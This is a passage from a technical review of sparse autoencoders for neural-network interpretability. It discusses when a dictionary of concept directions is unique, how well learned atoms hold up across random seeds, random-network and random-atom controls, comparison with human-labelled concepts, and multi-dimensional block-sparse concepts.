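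If real concepts have this structure, OrtSAE's penalty helps between parents and children but does harm between siblings. Two sibling atoms with a cosine of 0.5 would each incur a penalty of at least 0.25 whenever they shared a chunk, although nothing is wrong with them. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies its orthogonality penalty only to top-level features, so it doesn't penalize the concepts below them. The penalty is meant to prevent several features for "dog".

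The objection does not apply to the co-active penalty when sibling concepts exclude each other. A small patch seldom shows both a poodle and a terrier, so their atoms could be almost parallel without being penalised. The margin also allows moderate similarity between concepts that do appear together. But the penalty would still push apart concepts that are very similar and usually present together, as "wheel" and "tyre" may be. How much this matters cannot be judged from ConSDL's tests on artificial data, because their atoms have random directions and activate independently.

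Because the co-active penalty exempts atoms that never fire together, it also misses absorption. Once the atom for "short" has turned to (0.71, 0.71), the "starts with S" unit is off whenever the "short" unit is on. Their cosine is 0.71, but the co-active penalty never compares them, while OrtSAE's penalty does. Choi, Lim and colleagues did not measure absorption, but one of their examples may show it. An atom for golden retrievers in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six atoms in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. The six had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original atom and about 0.5 with one another. The researchers present them as finer concepts, and they may well be, but these values are also close to the 0.71 and 0.5 that would result if each of six specific atoms absorbed an equal share of a general "retriever" direction. The ordinary ReLU and TopK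 autoencoders kept an almost identical retriever atom at both sizes.

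## Do sparse dictionaries recover real concepts? Proofs and control experiments

A dictionary with no dead atoms and no duplicates can still consist of directions the network does not use. Mathematicians have worked out when only one dictionary can fit the data, and control experiments give some idea of how far real autoencoders are from that ideal.

### When only one dictionary fits

Suppose "wheel" and "tyre" always appear together, and a network's activations on two patches are (7, 1) and (5, 5). Two dictionaries explain these patches equally well.

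| Patch | Dictionary A: amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Dictionary B: amounts of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | 7 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| (5, 5) | 5 and 5 | 7 and 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the patches exactly, with non-negative amounts and the same total activity. In both, the atoms have length 1, are at right angles and fire equally often. Penalties on activity, firing rates or similarity therefore favor neither dictionary. A third patch that shows only a wheel, with activation (3, 0), would break the tie, because reconstructing it takes one atom from dictionary A but two from dictionary B, in amounts of 1.8 and 2.4.

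Squires and Ravikumar use their general framework to rederive a classic result about when such ties are impossible. It has three conditions:

- Each activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, with no noise.
- No input contains more than s concepts, but every combination of s concepts occurs, in freely varying amounts.
- Any 2s of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

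Any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and produce the same activations can differ only in the order and scale of their atoms.

The third condition ensures that each activation has only one sparse description. If two descriptions with s concepts each gave the same activation, their difference would be a weighted sum of at most 2s directions equal to zero, which the condition rules out. The second condition helps determine the directions themselves. Activations of patches with a wheel and a window fill one plane, those of patches with a wheel and brick fill another, and the two planes meet only along the wheel direction. In the example above, "wheel" never appears without "tyre", so there is no second plane to single out the wheel direction.

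Two identical atoms violate the third condition even when s is 1, so removing duplicates is necessary for uniqueness. It is not sufficient, because similarity penalties compare atoms only in pairs. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) are all different, but the third is a weighted sum of the first two. If two concepts can be active at once, the activation (1, 1) could come from the first two together or from the third alone.

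The second condition is implausible for real concepts, since many of them, such as "greenhouse" and "submarine", may never occur together. The result also assumes unlimited data and does not show that training will find the unique answer. Squires and Ravikumar note that the result doesn't cover ordinary sparse autoencoders, which do not enforce the third condition, though a user can check for uniqueness after training.

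### What an autoencoder recovers

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified autoencoder with no biases or sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share weights. They prove that if the overlapping features point in opposite directions or form regular polygons, the true directions are an optimal set of atoms. However, the estimated amounts of each feature can be badly wrong even with those atoms.

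In one of their examples, three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane and are present in amounts of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. They sum to the activation (0.17, 0.3), and the three units output 0.3, 0 and 0. The outputs are zero for two features that are present because each feature partly cancels the others. The encoder is only part of the problem. Amounts of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation, so even a perfect search for a sparse description would return the wrong amounts.

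When only one of these features is present, its unit outputs the right amount and the other two stay at zero. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes complete as features become so rare that an input almost never contains two of them. With 10,000 equally common features, each would have to appear in far fewer than one input in 10,000. Autoencoders for language models typically have dozens of active units per token, so this proof gives little reason to expect complete recovery in them. The simplification also matters, because a negative bias can silence weak responses caused by overlap. The recovery theorem for Group Bias Adaptation relies on such biases and allows a few features per input.

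A unique solution can still be hard to find. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per input. Any 100 such directions are linearly independent, and inputs with more than 50 active features are extremely unlikely, so the data nearly satisfy the conditions for uniqueness. When all features were equally common, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200, although its reconstructions explained about two thirds of the variance.

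The researchers then varied the features' frequencies from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, while the other designs recovered the 7–9% mentioned earlier. All four found mainly the most common features. TopK's hard limit on the number of active units clearly helped, but it did not solve the problem of rare concepts.

### Changing only the random seed

For real networks, researchers instead retrain the same autoencoder from different random starting weights. If there is one right dictionary and training finds it, the same atoms should appear each time.

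*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports how many units such autoencoders share. Paulo and Belrose paired the units of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. The autoencoders shared 42% of about 33,000 units on Pythia-160M and 30% of about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

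Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries and more active units per token reduced it. One of the units without a counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run can miss concepts that a person would recognise.

The results of a larger follow-up are less discouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 units on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each atom, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average atom recurred in about 75% of runs. They call an atom stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The table compares autoencoder designs on the same layer, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary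 to work with several values of k.

| Design | Active units per token | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible atoms but the worst reconstruction. Some designs, such as JumpReLU, offer a better compromise. With 93 active units, JumpReLU explained as much variance (0.902) as TopK did with 80, but only 3.8% of its atoms were unstable, compared with 11.8% of TopK's. Longer training made TopK more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of its atoms were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

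The unstable atoms contributed relatively little. They fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones to allow for the lower firing rates, but removing the unstable atoms still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Instability may therefore not matter much for explaining what the model usually does, but it matters more to someone looking for rare concepts.

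The researchers also pooled the distinct atoms from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable atoms, but the method requires training several autoencoders first.

An atom that recurs across training runs is not necessarily correct. If the training objective favours absorption, for example, every run may learn the same distorted atom. Duplicate atoms can also inflate measured recurrence, as Choi, Lim and colleagues argued about their own consistency scores.

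### Random networks and random atoms

An untrained network has learned no concepts, so any concepts an autoencoder appears to find in it must come from the text or from the network's design. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each unit, then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of passages fitted that explanation.

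The scores for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model, and random networks did noticeably worse only among the smaller models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never had the same representation twice. Those scores were close to chance.

A random network still processes a given word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a unit for that word. The explanation "fires on the word 'however'" would then be accurate without describing anything the network had learned. In support of this account, most units in random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas units in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

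Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed test on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable atoms fell sharply. Retraining with new seeds can therefore reveal a failure that does not show up in the explanation scores.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. One version froze the atoms at their random starting directions, and another froze the encoder's directions. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each atom move but kept its cosine with its starting direction at 0.8 or above. The table gives their results on Gemma 2 2B, using JumpReLU for the first row and BatchTopK for the others. The detection row shows how accurately the best single unit detects a labelled concept. The editing row gives scores for attempts to change one fact about something, such as a city's country,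 without changing others.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen atoms | Frozen atoms | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Explanation accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detection | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The evidence for the paper's main claim, that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, comes mostly from the soft-frozen version. In that version, atoms can align with concepts much more closely than random directions do. For example, an atom made of 0.8 times its random starting direction and 0.6 times a perpendicular concept direction satisfies the limit, and its cosine with the concept is 0.6. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically has a cosine of about 0.02. The result therefore shows that autoencoders can do well on the usual tests despite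 large errors in direction, not that random directions do as well as learned ones.

Fully frozen atoms were clearly worse than the trained version at reconstruction and editing. They matched it in detection, but detection depends on when a unit fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained. The frozen encoder, a harder test, scored 0.65. This was well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, probably because some of its roughly 74,000 random detectors fit a given concept by chance. A detection score therefore means little without a random baseline of the same size.

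### Comparison with human concepts

An autoencoder's atoms should be able to express the concepts people expect to be present. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, took their reference directions from concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict concepts chosen by people and then base their answer on those predictions.

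A concept cone is the set of all directions formed by adding a dictionary's atoms in non-negative amounts. For example, the cone of the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), for which the closest point in the cone is (0.6, 0). The study's coverage score is the squared length of what can be rebuilt from the atoms divided by the squared length of the human directions. Ignoring a small sparsity penalty, the score for (0.6, −0.8) would be 0.36.

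The other scores compare the two sets of concepts by their activations on images. R² measures how well a weighted sum of the autoencoder's activations predicts the human concepts' activations. F1 measures how well the two sets agree on the 20 strongest concepts in each image. The table compares trained TopK autoencoders with untrained ones.

| Network and images | Autoencoder | Coverage | R² | F1 |
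|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-50, birds | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.060 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.151 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.048 |

Random dictionaries had much higher coverage, because their atoms point in all directions and can be combined to form almost any vector. The trained autoencoders did better on the other scores, but F1 was low for every dictionary. Even on the bird data, where R² was almost perfect, the information was spread over many atoms, and the strongest units seldom corresponded to the strongest human concepts.

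Rocchi and colleagues then varied the sparsity and size of the TopK dictionaries. Allowing more active units improved coverage, R² and F1, but individual atoms aligned less closely with human directions. They found the best balance at a sparsity of "0.01–0.05%" and a dictionary with about twice as many atoms as the activation has dimensions. The percent sign is probably a mistake. For ResNet-50, a dictionary of that size has 4,096 atoms, so 0.01–0.05% would mean 0.4 to 2 active units, while proportions of 0.01 to 0.05 would mean a much more plausible 41 to 205.

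This range is at best a rough guide, because it depends on how a user weights conflicting scores, one of which favours random dictionaries. Rocchi and colleagues also warn that the human concepts are a partial and possibly biased reference. A larger dictionary might contain good concepts that are missing from the bottleneck model.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested a more practical use, deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an image or text. They first studied directions learned from labels. In transformers, many tokens that belong to a concept activate its direction no more than unrelated tokens do, but a few activate it very strongly. Using only the strongest token gave an F1 score of 0.83 on a set of everyday photographs, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens. Detection was usually best with a threshold that only the top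 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded.

This pattern did not hold for units from existing sparse autoencoders for CLIP and the language model Gemma. The researchers picked the best unit for each labelled concept. On the same photographs, the strongest token and the average both gave an F1 of about 0.58. Their scores also differed by about 0.01 or less on five other datasets, and moving the threshold made little difference. The F1 is lower here than for the labelled directions, but the comparison is not fair because those directions came from a different model.

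Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the results may be flat because the sparsity penalty shrinks activations, which reduces the contrast between strong and moderate ones. In the simplest case, shrinkage alone would not reduce this contrast. In the earlier example with one atom, the L1 penalty lowered an amount of 3 to 2.5. It would also lower 1 to 0.5, so the difference stays the same and the ratio rises from 3 to 5. The flat results might even be a good sign, because lowering the threshold lets in little noise if the autoencoder has already set most unrelated tokens to zero. Training L1 and TopK autoencoders on the same model would help decide between these explanations, but the study used only existing autoencoders.

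### Concepts with more than one dimension

All these tests treat a concept as a single direction, but one direction cannot capture how some concepts vary. A curve, for example, can have any orientation, and the orientations form a circle. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups atoms into blocks. Its block-sparse featurizers limit how many blocks are active but let the amounts within an active block take any values, including negative ones. The length of a block's vector of amounts shows how strongly the concept is present, and the vector's direction shows which variety it is.

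Dictionaries A and B from the start of this section are the same block written in two ways. For the patch (7, 1), the amounts are 7 and 1 in one and 5 and 5 in the other, but both pairs have a length of 7.07. A block-sparse method treats the whole plane as the concept, so there is no need to choose between A and B.

In an artificial test with known circles, spheres and other shapes, the block methods recovered 93–97% of the variance of each concept's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. The test data fit the method's assumptions, so the evidence from the image network DINOv3 is more informative. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description of DINOv3's activations at a fixed accuracy. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, they used only about three on average.

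They also revisited InceptionV1, an older image classifier with well-known curve-detecting neurons. Each of these neurons, and each atom of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, responds to a narrow range of orientations, while a single block covered all orientations.

Multi-dimensional concepts may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the part of the space occupied by unstable atoms recurred across seeds, even though the individual atoms did not. But this region is large, spreading over roughly 59–65% of GPT-2's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms. Some of that gap may be because there were about five times as many stable atoms.

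They tested the idea on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The first 80 recurred almost every time, but the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Different choices of direction within the plane cannot fully explain the lower rate, because with four evenly spaced atoms, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of an atom, which is close enough to meet the 0.7 threshold. Many of the learned atoms must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane. Perhaps a few atoms were enough to describe the plane, leaving no consistent structure for the rest to fit.

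Multi-dimensional concepts cause duplicate counts to err in both directions. Suppose an autoencoder divides a circle of curve orientations among evenly spaced atoms in a plane. With eight atoms, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71, so Yeh and colleagues' cut-off of 0.95 would find no duplicates. With 20 atoms, the cosine is 0.951, and every atom would count as a duplicate of both its neighbours. The 20 atoms together represent one concept, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation, so deleting half of them would make the description coarser.

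The opposite error can occur when comparing two dictionaries. The directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span the same three dimensions as (0.67, −0.67, 0.33), (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.33, −0.67). No direction in the first set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the second, so a seed test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches. Comparing the spaces that groups of atoms span would avoid this error, but with an ordinary autoencoder someone must first work out which atoms belong together.
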